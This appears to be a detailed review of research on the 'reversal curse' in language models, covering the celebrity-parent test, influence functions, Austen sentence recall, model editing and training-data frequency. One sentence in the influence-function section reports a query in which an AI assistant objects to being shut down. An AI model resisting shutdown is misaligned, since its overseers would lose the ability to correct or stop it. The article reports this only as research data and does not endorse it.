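These examples may have biased the test slightly. The only example that asks for someone's child is about one of the most famous people in the world, and the only example about an obscure person has the answer "I don't know". Most of the test questions that ask for a child name an obscure parent, so the examples may have made GPT-4 more likely to decline. The Llama models received a longer prompt with six examples, one of which gives Jennifer Lawrence as a child of Karen Lawrence.

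### GPT-3.5 and Llama-1

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and several Llama-1 models on the same 1,573 pairs and reported that all of them were much better at naming the parent than the child.

GPT-3.5's score is the average share of correct answers over ten attempts at temperature 1. For Llama-1, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct name. The two measures are nearly equivalent, because a name with a probability of 0.3 will come up in about three out of ten answers at temperature 1. The scoring behind GPT-4's 33% is more lenient than either, since it counts one correct answer in ten attempts as a success.

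The caption of the bar chart gives GPT-4's child score as 28% instead of 33%, without explaining why. The 28% is probably GPT-4's average over the ten answers, as for GPT-3.5. If so, GPT-4 was very consistent. If every attempt at every question had had a 28% chance of success, GPT-4 would have named the celebrity at least once for 96% of the parents. It did so for only 33%, and about 85% of its answers for those parents were right, so further attempts would have added little.

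### What the percentages count

The headline figures of 79% and 33% have different denominators.

| Figure for GPT-4 | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | Parents that GPT-4 named (1,573) | 2,000 possible parents, two for each celebrity |
| 33% | Parents for whom it named the celebrity at least once in ten answers (about 519) | The 1,573 pairs |
| 28% | Probably the average share of answers that named the celebrity | The 1,573 pairs |

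*Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, The Decoder's press report on the paper, gives 519 as the number of facts that the model could reproduce in only one direction. But 519 is 33.0% of 1,573, so it looks like the number of pairs that GPT-4 could reproduce in *both* directions, which would leave 1,054 one-way facts. The match could be a coincidence if the team counted one-way facts by some other rule.

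### The answer key

GPT-4 supplied the parents' names itself, and Berglund and colleagues describe no check against an outside source. The 79% may therefore measure how often GPT-4 offered a name rather than how often it was right.

Wrong parent names would make the gap look larger than it is. If GPT-4 made up a name for an actor's father, that answer would raise the parent score. When the team then asked for that man's child, GPT-4 would be unlikely to name the actor. The test would count this as a failure to reverse a fact, even though the original answer was false.

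*Examining the Reversal Curse on GPT models*, a University of Pennsylvania project by Gandhi that hasn't been peer-reviewed, raises the same concern. Gandhi repeated the test with the same 1,000 celebrities, obtained 1,515 parents from GPT-4, and found similar results for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When asked to confirm the parents it had named, GPT-4 answered yes only 59% of the time.

The 59% figure shows that GPT-4 is a poor judge of its own answers, not that the other 41% of the parents were wrong. In one answer, GPT-4 denied that Michael Gadot is Gal Gadot's father and then named him as her father in the next sentence. Such unreliable judgments are a good reason to take the answer key from another source.

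The paper also gives no rule for matching names. Tom Cruise was born Thomas Cruise Mapother IV, and a strict string comparison with "Tom Cruise" would mark his birth name wrong. This probably affects only a few celebrities, but it would mostly lower the child score, because celebrities are more likely than their parents to have stage names.

### Keeping only the parents GPT-4 could name

The team asked for a parent's celebrity child only when GPT-4 had already named that parent. Choosing facts this way can produce a gap in accuracy between the two directions even if a model knows both equally well.

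Suppose a model can answer 60% of parent questions and 60% of child questions about 1,000 facts, and knowing a fact in one direction makes it no more likely to know it in the other. If experimenters keep only the facts with a correct parent answer, 600 remain. The model scores 100% on the parent questions for these facts, because the experimenters selected them that way, and 60% (360 out of 600) on the child questions. The 400 discarded facts include 240 that the model could answer only in the child direction, but the experimenters never ask it those child questions.

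Comparing GPT-4's 33% with 100% on the same pairs would therefore be misleading, so Berglund and colleagues leave GPT-4 out of their bar chart. Their headline comparison, 79% with 33%, is better because the 79% covers all 2,000 possible parents. In the example above, the equivalent comparison would be 60% with 60%, with no gap. If GPT-4 were also equally accurate in both directions, and its success in one were independent of its success in the other, it should have answered about 79% of the child questions correctly.

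The independence assumption may not hold, since GPT-4 might have been unusually good at child questions about the parents it failed to name. But even if it could have answered the child question for all 427 of those parents, its total would be 519 + 427 = 946 out of 2,000, or 47%, still far below 79%.

Errors in the answer key could close the rest of the gap only in an extreme case, where at least 314 of the 1,573 named parents were wrong and GPT-4 could answer the child question for every real parent missing from the list. Selection may therefore explain some of the difference, but it can't plausibly explain all of it.

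GPT-3.5 and Llama-1 avoid part of this problem because their answers weren't used to choose the pairs, so their parent scores could have come out at any level. But GPT-4 could answer the parent question for every pair, and models trained on similar text tend to answer the same questions correctly. Suppose a second model also answers 60% of all questions in each direction, but can name 80% of the parents GPT-4 can name and 30% of the others. On the 600 facts kept in the example, it would score 80% on parent questions and, if its success on child questions is unrelated to which parents GPT-4 can name, 60% on child questions. That 20-point gap would come entirely from using GPT-4's answers to select the facts.

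Gandhi suggests compiling the pairs from a trusted source instead, which would remove the selection effect and provide a reliable answer key.

### Famous and obscure names

The test would have another problem even if the list of celebrities and their parents were perfect, because the parent questions all start from a famous name and most of the child questions start from an obscure one. A model's training text contains far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother, so his name may be a more effective cue, whatever the order of the words in that text.

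Commenting on the LessWrong post by Berglund and colleagues, one reader predicted that people would show the same gap, because they store the fact under the celebrity and not the parent. Another expected people to do better at naming the child when given the parent, because many who would recognise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name couldn't produce it. Evans liked the idea of testing this on people and offered to include any results in a later version of the paper, but the published version has no such test.

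The second reader suggested that a fairer experiment on people would use pairs in which both items are equally well known. The same design would help with language models. The actors Goldie Hawn and Kate Hudson, who are mother and daughter, would make a good pair, since both are famous and they have different surnames. If models answered one of the two questions much better than the other for such pairs, the parent's obscurity couldn't be the reason.

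Berglund and colleagues attribute the gap to text mentioning the parent before the celebrity less often than the other way around. Their experiment can't separate this from an effect of fame, since most parents who are rarely mentioned first are also rarely mentioned at all.

### Brothers and sisters

The question "Name a child of [parent]" has several right answers if the parent has several children, but the test accepts only the celebrity on the list. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses the celebrity questions to study whether models retract wrong answers, and one of its questions is "Name a child of Joe Jackson." His children include Michael and Janet Jackson, so a model could answer correctly and still fail the test.

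Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times to allow for this. If a model were equally likely to name any of three children, a given child would appear at least once in ten answers 98% of the time. With ten children, that falls to 65%. Repetition helps less if the model usually names the same child. If 2% of its answers to the Joe Jackson question were "Janet Jackson", she would appear at least once in ten answers 18% of the time.

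This can't matter much for most of the list, because the expected answer is one of the 1,000 most popular people on IMDb and will usually be the best-known child in the family. GPT-4's consistency also suggests that it didn't often switch between siblings.

Having several correct children per parent affects the other models' scores more, because those scores average the probability given to the expected name. If Llama-1 gave each of a parent's three children a probability of one third, it would score only 33% on that question, even though all three names were correct. The parent question avoids this problem because it specifies the mother or the father. Accepting any real child as correct would be fairer. Jeon and colleagues made a similar allowance in the other direction when they fine-tuned models on parent-child pairs, accepting either parent when both were valid answers.

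### Surnames

A shared surname can reveal the answer when a model is asked to name a parent's celebrity child. A model that had never read about Karen Lawrence might still guess that she has a child called Jennifer Lawrence, because Jennifer is the most famous person with that surname. The surname helps much less when the model is asked to name a celebrity's parent. Knowing that Jennifer Lawrence's mother is probably also called Lawrence doesn't reveal that her first name is Karen.

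Shared surnames therefore make the gap look smaller, and some of GPT-4's 33% may come from guessing. In their LessWrong post, Berglund and colleagues predicted that GPT-4 would fail reliably on less famous celebrities whose surname differs from their parent's, and gave the actor Gabriel Macht as an example. Splitting the 1,573 pairs by whether the surnames match would show how much of the score depends on guessing, but the paper doesn't report this.

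A surname can also lead the model to the wrong person. In one of Gandhi's examples, GPT-4 denied that Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and added that he is not the son of Michelle Pfeiffer, whom nobody had mentioned. When asked about Aaron Taylor-Johnson's father, Robert Johnson, it brought up the famous musician of that name. Common names make the child question harder, because even a well-informed person might ask which Robert Johnson was meant.

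Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, is an awkward example because different sources call her by different names. A LessWrong reader pointed this out, and a member of the team agreed that the example was "not well chosen". The reader thought most of the other examples were sound. Since the team tested 1,573 pairs, the result doesn't depend on this one.

### Refusals to protect privacy

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals. Mary Lee Pfeiffer isn't a public figure, so GPT-4 might decline to name her son even if it could. Outside the experiment, a reporter for The Decoder asked GPT-4 who her son was, and it declined to answer, citing the "privacy of non-public persons".

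Such training would probably affect the two questions unequally. Naming Cruise's mother also reveals something about a private person, but the question contains only a celebrity's name, so it may be less likely to trigger a refusal.

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that this could make GPT-4 look worse than it is. They therefore tested the Llama-1 models, which had been pretrained but not trained further in how to respond to users. These models showed the same kind of gap, so privacy training can't be the only cause. The Llama prompt still allowed "I don't know" as an answer and included an example of it, so the models may still have declined some questions they could have answered.

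The paper doesn't separate refusals from wrong names, so it's unclear how much privacy training affected GPT-4's own score. Refusals could explain little of the gap if GPT-4 mostly named the wrong people, but if it mostly declined to answer, the 33% would be a poor measure of what it could recall.

### Changing the prompt

Berglund and colleagues warn in a footnote that slightly different prompts might give higher accuracy, and they mention in their LessWrong post that GPT-4 could sometimes name Cruise when they reworded the question. The 33% figure is therefore specific to one prompt. A different prompt might also change the parent score, so a fair comparison would have to try each wording in both directions.

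Some prompts help GPT-4 name a celebrity from the parent's name. One LessWrong reader told it to list famous celebrities and their mothers if it didn't know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, which usually led to the right answer. GPT-4 can recall the fact in the forward direction, writing "Tom Cruise" and then "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Once both names are in the text, it only has to match the mother to the question.

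The method is useful to someone who wants the answer, but it isn't reverse recall. It also works best for famous people, because a model asked to list celebrities will name Tom Cruise quickly but might never name Gabriel Macht.

Evans posted instructions for readers who wanted to run their own tests, telling them to choose lesser-known celebrities whose surname differs from their parent's, check that the model can name the parent, and then ask for the child in a separate conversation that never mentions the child's name. This prevents the model from using a shared surname or its earlier answer as a clue. The method works well for finding individual failures but poorly for estimating how common they are, because it only tests pairs for which the model has already named the parent.

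### Models since 2023

Asking for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise, is no longer a useful test for new models. Articles about the reversal curse have repeatedly printed the question with its answer, so a model trained on them has seen the fact in the reverse direction, with her name before his. Zero to Mastery's online course page *Exercise* tells students that newer models will probably answer correctly, and hints that they should compare the study's date with the end of the model's training data.

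*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still illustrates the reversal curse with GPT-4's failure to name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It lists "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as the model's training text, although OpenAI hasn't published the text GPT-4 was trained on.

The rest of the list is less famous, but the team published it online in 2023, so later models may have trained on it too. A new test would ideally use different celebrities.

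As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of the celebrity test on models from 2025 or 2026. Cost can't be the obstacle, since Berglund and colleagues spent only about $100 on OpenAI's service. Other groups have reused the pairs in different experiments. Golovneva and colleagues tested small models pretrained on reversed text, and Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned newer models on the pairs before questioning them. Neither experiment shows how well a current commercial model answers the original questions.

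The nearest substitute is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. All but Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer answers to reverse questions than to forward ones. GPT-5's recall rate was 74% on reverse questions and 82.9% on forward ones. The weak claim still holds for most of these newer models on this set of facts.

GPT-5's nine-point gap on the Wikipedia test isn't comparable with GPT-4's 46-point gap on the celebrity test, because the tests use different facts and the Wikipedia test doesn't rely on GPT-4 to choose them. In the Wikipedia study, the gap between forward and reverse questions narrowed when models could think before answering, perhaps because they used the extra text to search through candidates, as GPT-4 did when told to list celebrities and their mothers. A rerun of the celebrity test would need to report scores with and without thinking,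 because only the scores without it would be comparable with the 2023 results.

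## Influence functions, preceding sentences and edited facts

The celebrity test can't show why GPT-4 did worse on child questions, because the model's training text is unknown. Other researchers have tested pretrained models with less guesswork by estimating the effect of texts they wrote themselves, asking for sentences from novels, where the sentence order is known, and changing single facts inside a model.

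### Estimating the effect of one training text

Grosse and colleagues wanted to know how a pretrained model's answers would change if its training set contained one more text. Retraining the model for every text would take far too much compute, so they used influence functions, a statistical technique that uses the trained model to estimate the change.

Each query has a prompt, such as "The first President of the United States was", and a completion, "George Washington". The estimated influence of a training text z on the query is

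influence(z) = −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is the log-probability of the completion after the prompt, and L(z) is the model's loss on the text. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which explains the minus sign. The gradient ∇f is the direction that makes the completion more probable. Influence is high when training on the text would push the weights in that direction. The matrix G discounts changes that would disturb the model's other predictions, and λ limits how far the weights can move.

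The main approximation treats the effect as linear. The formula uses the slope at the final weights, so it describes a very small step and may miss effects that build up over many steps. The researchers also counted only the weights in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's representation separately, and left out the attention weights.

A reversed pair would have exactly zero influence in the one-token model described earlier, but its influence could be well above zero in a deep network.

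### The first president of Astrobia

The researchers first noticed the effect of order in real training text. For the George Washington query, the most influential texts consistently mentioned the first president before naming Washington. But they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and real texts differ in many ways besides order. The researchers therefore wrote texts about an invented country and calculated the influence each would have, without training on any of them. The prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", and the completion was "Zorald Pfaff".

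| Text | Estimated influence |
|---|---|
| The fact in various wordings, office before name | High |
| Office before name, with the meaning changed | Reduced |
| Office without the name | Near zero |
| Name before office | Much lower than in the first row |
| Name without the office | About the same as for name before office |

The text with the name first still has some influence, but this comes from the name alone, since the influence stays the same when the researchers delete the words about the presidency. A text that contains "Zorald Pfaff" makes that string a little more probable in general, so the influence is not evidence of weak learning in the reverse direction. Berglund and colleagues compared correct names with random ones to remove the same effect.

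The result was the same for Gleem, an invented substance made of "hydrogenium and oxium". A text that named the ingredients first still had a small influence, and deleting "Gleem" from it made essentially no difference.

Influence functions can detect more than overlapping words. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared the query's theme, and the top one was a science-fiction scene about a lonely computer. Larger models thus generalised more abstractly in other respects but remained sensitive to order.

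### English before Mandarin

Grosse and colleagues found a similar effect in translation. Their query was an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog, followed by its Mandarin translation. The 100 most influential training texts mostly put English before Mandarin. Swapping the two languages in these texts cut their influence by at least a factor of ten, according to the researchers, although the one example they print in full shows a smaller drop:

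| Version of the text | Influence |
|---|---|
| English, then Mandarin | 0.116 |
| Mandarin, then English | 0.030 |
| Mandarin only | 0.020 |

Most of the influence left after the swap seems to come from the Mandarin. Subtracting 0.020 from both of the other figures leaves 0.096 for the English when it comes first and 0.010 when it comes second.

This example is about a pop star's career, not dogs or frisbees. It influences the query by training the model to write Mandarin after English. The translation test therefore extends the order effect to a skill, but it isn't direct evidence about whether models learn facts in reverse.

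### A possible cause, and the limits of the estimate

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because a transformer processes the words it has read from the lowest layers upwards, but works out the details of the next word in the top layers. Training on a sentence that begins with "George Washington" would change how the lower layers represent him, whereas naming him as an answer depends on the upper layers. The layers don't share weights, so an update to one set doesn't directly update the other.

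This experiment is the best available evidence for the strong claim in large models pretrained on ordinary text. It measures log-probability, so it could have detected learning too weak to change a model's answer, and its control separates the effect of the fact from the effect of the name. It also partly answers the objection that the reversal curse might come from fine-tuning on short, artificial sentences, because the George Washington texts are real pretraining data.

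Influence functions estimate only the immediate effect of one text on a finished model. The researchers acknowledge that models might learn to generalise across word orders through nonlinear processes that this method doesn't capture. They checked their calculations against a modified training objective that keeps the weights close to their final values, but not against full retraining. The result makes it unlikely that training on a single forward sentence makes its reverse appreciably more probable, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model could learn over the whole of pretraining.

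### The sentence before

Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between June and September 2023 on text whose order is well known. They took pairs of consecutive sentences from Jane Austen's six novels, gave the models one sentence of each pair, and asked for the sentence before or after it. Both sentences had to be between 50 and 300 characters long, which excluded short ones such as "What is his name?" *Pride and Prejudice* supplied 2,873 pairs. GPT-4's accuracy on them was:

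| Sentence requested | Accuracy | Approximate number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 65.9% | 1,893 |
| Preceding | 0.8% | 23 |

This comparison avoids two problems with the celebrity test. The questions and answers in both directions are sentences from the same novel, so neither direction has more obscure names or harder answers. The training text also almost certainly had the sentences in their original order, since almost every copy of the novel prints them that way.

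Recalling a preceding line differs from reversing a relation. People state facts in either order, so a fact stated in one order is some evidence that its reverse will also appear in text. Nobody writes a novel's sentences in reverse order, so a pair of sentences gives no such evidence that the first will appear after the second. A model might therefore reverse facts perfectly and still fail the Austen test.

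The answers are also much longer than a name, so accuracy is even less likely to reveal partial learning. The 0.8% accuracy is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 recalls text much better forwards than backwards, but only weak evidence that it learned nothing in the backward direction.

### Biographies, idioms and poems

Allen-Zhu and Li tried three other tasks with both models. One comes closer to reversing a fact, because it gives a person's birth date, birthplace and occupation and asks for the name. From 582,659 Wikipedia biographies, they kept the 33,617 with complete details, then narrowed these to the 4,779 people whose birth dates GPT-3.5 could give correctly. As in the celebrity test, choosing people this way guarantees GPT-3.5 a high forward score, which can exaggerate the gap between forward and reverse scores.

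The other two tasks use material that many Chinese people learn at school. The researchers hid one character in each of 2,244 four-character idioms. Recovering the first character requires working backwards from the other three. They also hid one line in each of 233 pairs of lines from well-known poems. They estimate that an average person with a middle-school education in China would recover the first character of an idiom more than 80% of the time, but they didn't test people.

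Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that both models have great difficulty with reverse questions. They describe these tests only as illustrations, because they could not control the training text. The idioms are the most useful for comparing the models with people, who may also find it hard to recite a novel backwards.

### Why Bible verses are easier

However, the models could often give the Bible verse before a given one. In one example, GPT-4 wrote down the number of the given verse, 9:5, then subtracted one to get 9:4 and wrote out that verse.

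In Bible texts on the internet, the verse number sometimes comes before the verse and sometimes after it. GPT-4 can therefore learn to go from a verse to its number and from a number to its verse, and each step follows an order that occurs in training. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count this as a true reverse search. They suggest adding line numbers to other important documents so that models can use the same method.

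### Changing one fact inside a model

Model editing changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Meng and colleagues developed two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT. ROME treats an MLP layer as a store in which a vector called a key retrieves another vector, its value. To make a model say that Paris is the capital of England, ROME finds the key the model forms at the word "Paris" and changes the weights so that this key retrieves a value leading to "England". MEMIT spreads a similar change over several layers.

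Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested whether such edits also change the reverse answer in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*. After the edit about Paris, for example, a consistent model should name Paris when asked for the capital of England. They built their main test from 25 relations in the database Wikidata whose reverse question has only one answer. They kept an edit only if the model originally gave the true reverse answer (London) and not the new one (Paris), so every model scored zero before editing.

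Later versions of the paper added newer models. These are results for LLaMA-3 8B:

| Method | Where it puts the new fact | Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse statement, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 96.4% | 0.3% | 9.4% |
| ROME | Weights | 98.7% | 0.2% | 34.9% |
| MEMIT | Weights | 97.7% | 0.2% | 28.9% |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | 98.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| WISE | Added memory | 98.6% | 4.1% | 41.2% |
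| IKE | Prompt | 98.0% | 51.8% | 76.8% |

The methods that change the original weights almost never changed the reverse answer. They also scored below 4% on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-3 8B.

The yes-or-no scores are higher, but the question "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains both names, so a model can start from "Paris" and use the edit in its forward direction. A model would also score higher if it answered "yes" more often to everything, because every correct answer was "no" before the edit. A control question about another city, such as Rome, would detect this.

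### Competition from the old answer

These edits are harder to reverse than facts about invented people, because the model has already learned a different answer. To name Paris as England's capital, the model must assign "Paris" a higher probability than "London". Even IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples, reached only 51.8%, whereas GPT-3 reversed invented facts in its prompt almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues examined 1,000 of IKE's answers and found that most errors were the old answer. For example, the model still named Ed Cobb as the writer of "Tainted Love" after an edit that credited Hoagy Carmichael.

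Some reverse learning could therefore occur even when accuracy is near zero. Xu and colleagues also measured log-probabilities on LLaMA-3 8B and found that, with most methods, the new reverse answer became no more probable, and sometimes less. The old answer's probability hardly changed. Only IKE made the new answer more probable. These averages over many edits may hide small effects, but they show that competition from the old answer is not the whole explanation.

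### What a failed edit implies about training

An edit is a poor substitute for pretraining. Methods such as ROME are designed to change one answer without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour, so it isn't surprising that the change is narrow. Fine-tuning is closer to ordinary training, but it also happens after pretraining.

Edits to masked diffusion models make the difference clearer. Jeon and colleagues had found that one of these models, LLaDA, could learn to answer in reverse from forward facts. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited LLaDA and Dream and tested them on reverse questions from Xu and colleagues' collection:

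| Edit | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both, fitted to several partly hidden versions of the sentence | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The scores start at about 20% because the unedited models already preferred some of the new answers, so they aren't comparable with the near-zero scores for LLaMA-3. The forward edit worked on about 95% of forward questions in both models but did not change the reverse score. Even a model that can learn in reverse from forward training may therefore show no reverse effect from a forward edit, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence about what the model would learn from text.

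Guo and colleagues traced the cause to the step where these models look up a fact. The first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever entity is visible, and the early MLP layers use the result as a key, so a question that mentions Paris produces a different key from one that mentions England. In LLaDA, reworded forward questions activated about 61% of a forward edit, while reverse questions activated only 8%. Adding a reverse edit raised the figure for reverse questions to 56%.

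This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models seem to store the two directions of a fact separately, even after training that lets them answer both questions. But a forward edit could also fail to change the answer to the reverse question because it changes only how the model gets from Paris to the fact, without changing a record that both directions share.

Edits do carry over to the reverse in some models. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that some language models trained on a dataset of relations developed a bilinear representation. In this representation, a matrix for each relation links the vectors of two entities, so the same matrix can in principle serve both directions. Changing one fact in these models also changed its reverse and other facts that depended on it, while models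 without this structure failed to reverse facts or spread the edits. This is evidence against the idea that language models must store each direction separately. The edits to LLaMA and Qwen suggest that ordinary pretraining doesn't usually produce a structure that these editing methods can use.

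## How often each direction appears in training text

GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions asking for a celebrity's parent and 33% of questions asking for the parent's celebrity child. This gap could reflect how often each order appears in pretraining text. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the text puts the celebrity first, as in "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", more often than it puts the parent first. A model that learned each order separately would then have trained on more examples of the order used in the parent question.

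Golovneva and colleagues connect the idea to Zipf's law, the observation that a few items in a large body of text are very common and most are rare. A fact that appears only once appears in only one order, whereas popular facts probably appear in both. Suppose that each statement of a fact has a 90% chance of putting the celebrity first, independently of the others. The chance that every statement has the same order then falls quickly as the fact becomes more common:

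| Statements of the fact | Chance that all have the same order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

Golovneva and colleagues offer no counts, however, to show that rare facts really do appear in only one order.

### Names, pairs and statements

For any two names, we can count at least three things in a corpus: how often each name occurs, how many documents contain both, and how often the text states the relation in each order. The hypothesis about celebrities concerns only the third count, which is the hardest to measure. The invented counts below, for an actor and his mother, show how one count can be high while another is low.

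| Mother | Mentions of actor | Mentions of mother | Documents with both | Statements with actor first | Statements with mother first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, usually named second | 1,000,000 | 500 | 400 | 90 | 10 |
| Obscure, named first half the time | 1,000,000 | 500 | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| Famous, usually named second | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 400 | 90 | 10 |
| Famous, relation rarely stated | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 20,000 | 9 | 1 |

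If the order of statements causes the gap, a model should do worse on the child question whenever the text usually names the mother second, even if she is famous. If the gap arises because her name is rare, a model should do worse whenever she is obscure, even if half the statements name her first. In the last row, mother and son might both be actors whom film reviews often mention together. Far more documents would then contain both names than say the two are related.

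A rare name can still be a good clue. If each of the obscure mother's 500 mentions is in a different document, 80% of those documents also mention her son, so an ideal statistical predictor could easily answer the child question. A language model may answer it poorly because it has only 500 examples of her name to learn from, compared with a million of his.

### Documents that contain both names

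There is good evidence that models recall common facts better than rare ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested saved versions of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from the start of pretraining to step 400,000. They asked for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in each of twelve languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in Dolma, the model's public training corpus, that contain both names, such as France and Paris.

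The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, reached 0.95 by step 30,000, and was 0.93 at step 400,000.

These correlations describe groups of facts better than individual ones, since a probability of recall has to be averaged over many facts. They also pool all twelve languages, and English facts are more common in Dolma and better recalled. The same trend appears within single languages, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will recall an individual English fact. Liu and colleagues predicted that the model would recall a fact if at least 108 documents contained both names, and they were right 82% of the time. The model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right almost as often.

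Counting pairs of entities also gives different results from counting single entities. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, including a person's mother. They measured how well a simple linear map could approximate the steps OLMo takes to get from one entity to the other, for example from Miles Davis to the trumpet. The map's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often the two entities occurred together, but at only 0.66 with the frequency of the first entity and 0.59 with that of the second. This measures how a model represents a relation, not whether it recalls the fact, but it suggests that counting entities separately misses something important.

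Neither study recorded which name came first. A document containing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" adds one to the pair's count, and so does a document containing "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer." These results therefore support the idea that repetition helps, but they can't show that it helps in only one direction.

### Counting names in 11 terabytes of text

The study closest to the hypothesis about celebrities compares facts in both orders and counts the names in the training corpus. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, took facts from Wikidata5M, a subset of Wikidata, and chose four symmetric relations:

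| Relation | Facts in Wikidata5M | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Twin town | 39,191 | Is A twinned with B? |
| Spouse | 40,971 | Is A married to B? |
| Sibling | 54,960 | Does A have a sibling named B? |
| Shared border | 377,967 | Does A border with B? |

Symmetric relations allow a better-controlled comparison than "parent" and "child" would. Swapping the two names changes no other words, so neither direction can have an easier wording.

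The researchers searched version 1.7 of Dolma, which is 11 terabytes uncompressed. Because an ordinary text search reads the whole corpus for every name, they built an FM-index, a compressed index whose search time depends mainly on the length of the string being searched for. In a trial with 100 entities, this cut the search from 20 hours to 20 minutes.

Each entity's count includes all its names. About two-thirds of the entities had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and about 5% had more than 100,000. Counting mentions in Dolma itself was useful because they correlated only weakly with the entity's number of appearances in Wikidata (0.29 on a logarithmic scale).

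String counts merge people who share a name, so a little-known Robert Johnson would seem famous. If "Maradona" is one of Diego Maradona's listed names, his total also includes every mention of his brother Raul. These errors probably matter little when the groups' counts differ a hundredfold, but they would matter more in a finer analysis.

### The Maradona brothers in both orders

He et al. paired entities that had at least 100,000 mentions with rarer ones, which they divided into three bands: up to 1,000 mentions, 1,000 to 10,000, and 10,000 to 100,000. They then tested a model on each fact in both orders. For example, OLMo2-13B answered yes when asked whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but no when asked whether Raul has a sibling named Diego.

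The model was also asked to judge each fact as a true-or-false statement. The researchers used up to six names for each entity, giving up to 36 versions of a prompt, and counted a fact as recognised if the model accepted any version. Because both names are in the prompt, the test measures recognition rather than recall.

The table gives the results for the rarest band. Each cell shows the percentage of facts accepted when the common name comes first, followed by the percentage accepted when the rare name comes first. "n.s." means the difference is not statistically significant.

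| Relation and prompt | OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-13B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse, yes/no | 70.9 / 45.0 | 33.7 / 14.6 | 73.7 / 55.4 | 32.0 / 22.1 |
| Spouse, true/false | 64.7 / 38.3 | 38.0 / 25.6 | 62.3 / 44.4 | 68.7 / 54.4 |
| Sibling, yes/no | 78.6 / 67.5 | 40.8 / 37.4 | 88.4 / 69.2 | 58.2 / 44.9 |
| Sibling, true/false | 76.7 / 62.7 | 58.3 / 53.5 | 81.3 / 66.7 | 78.3 / 64.0 |
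| Twin town, yes/no | 17.6 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 1.5 | 88.8 / 86.8 (n.s.) | 39.3 / 37.5 (n.s.) |
| Twin town, true/false | 37.2 / 27.6 | 11.2 / 8.8 | 71.4 / 65.5 | 83.4 / 85.6 (n.s.) |
| Shared border, yes/no | 14.7 / 14.1 (n.s.) | 3.1 / 2.2 | 41.2 / 46.0 | 4.8 / 5.7 |
| Shared border, true/false | 14.1 / 13.5 (n.s.) | 5.9 / 5.4 | 15.9 / 19.1 | 21.9 / 28.1 |

For spouses and siblings, every model did better with the common name first, with every prompt. The largest gap was 26 points, for OLMo2-32B on spouses. Llama and Qwen showed a similar effect for people, although nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows how much their training text overlaps with Dolma.

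The results for places are less consistent. Llama and Qwen were significantly *more* likely to accept a shared border when the rare place came first. This may be because descriptions of a small place often begin with its name and then list its larger neighbours. If so, the order of the names in training text would explain the result better than their rarity. But OLMo2-13B has a small gap in the other direction, and nobody has checked how the texts are worded.

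In OLMo2-32B, the gap narrows as the rarer name becomes more common. On yes/no questions about siblings, it falls from 11.1 points in the rarest band to 4.8 in the middle band and 0.7 in the most common. For spouses, it falls from 25.9 to 17.9 to 9.0. Qwen doesn't follow this pattern consistently. Its gap for spouses is 9.9 points in the rarest band, 17.8 in the middle band and 9.7 in the most common.

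### McNemar's test

He and colleagues checked these differences with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. The test uses only the discordant pairs, which are the facts that the model accepts in just one order. It excludes facts that the model accepts in both orders or in neither, because they don't favour either order. If order made no difference, the discordant pairs should split about evenly between the two orders.

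Suppose a model judges 1,000 married couples. It accepts 350 in both orders, 150 in neither, 300 only with the common name first and 200 only with the rare name first. Its accuracy is 65% with the common name first and 55% with the rare name first. The test statistic is

χ² = (300 − 200)² / (300 + 200) = 10,000 / 500 = 20

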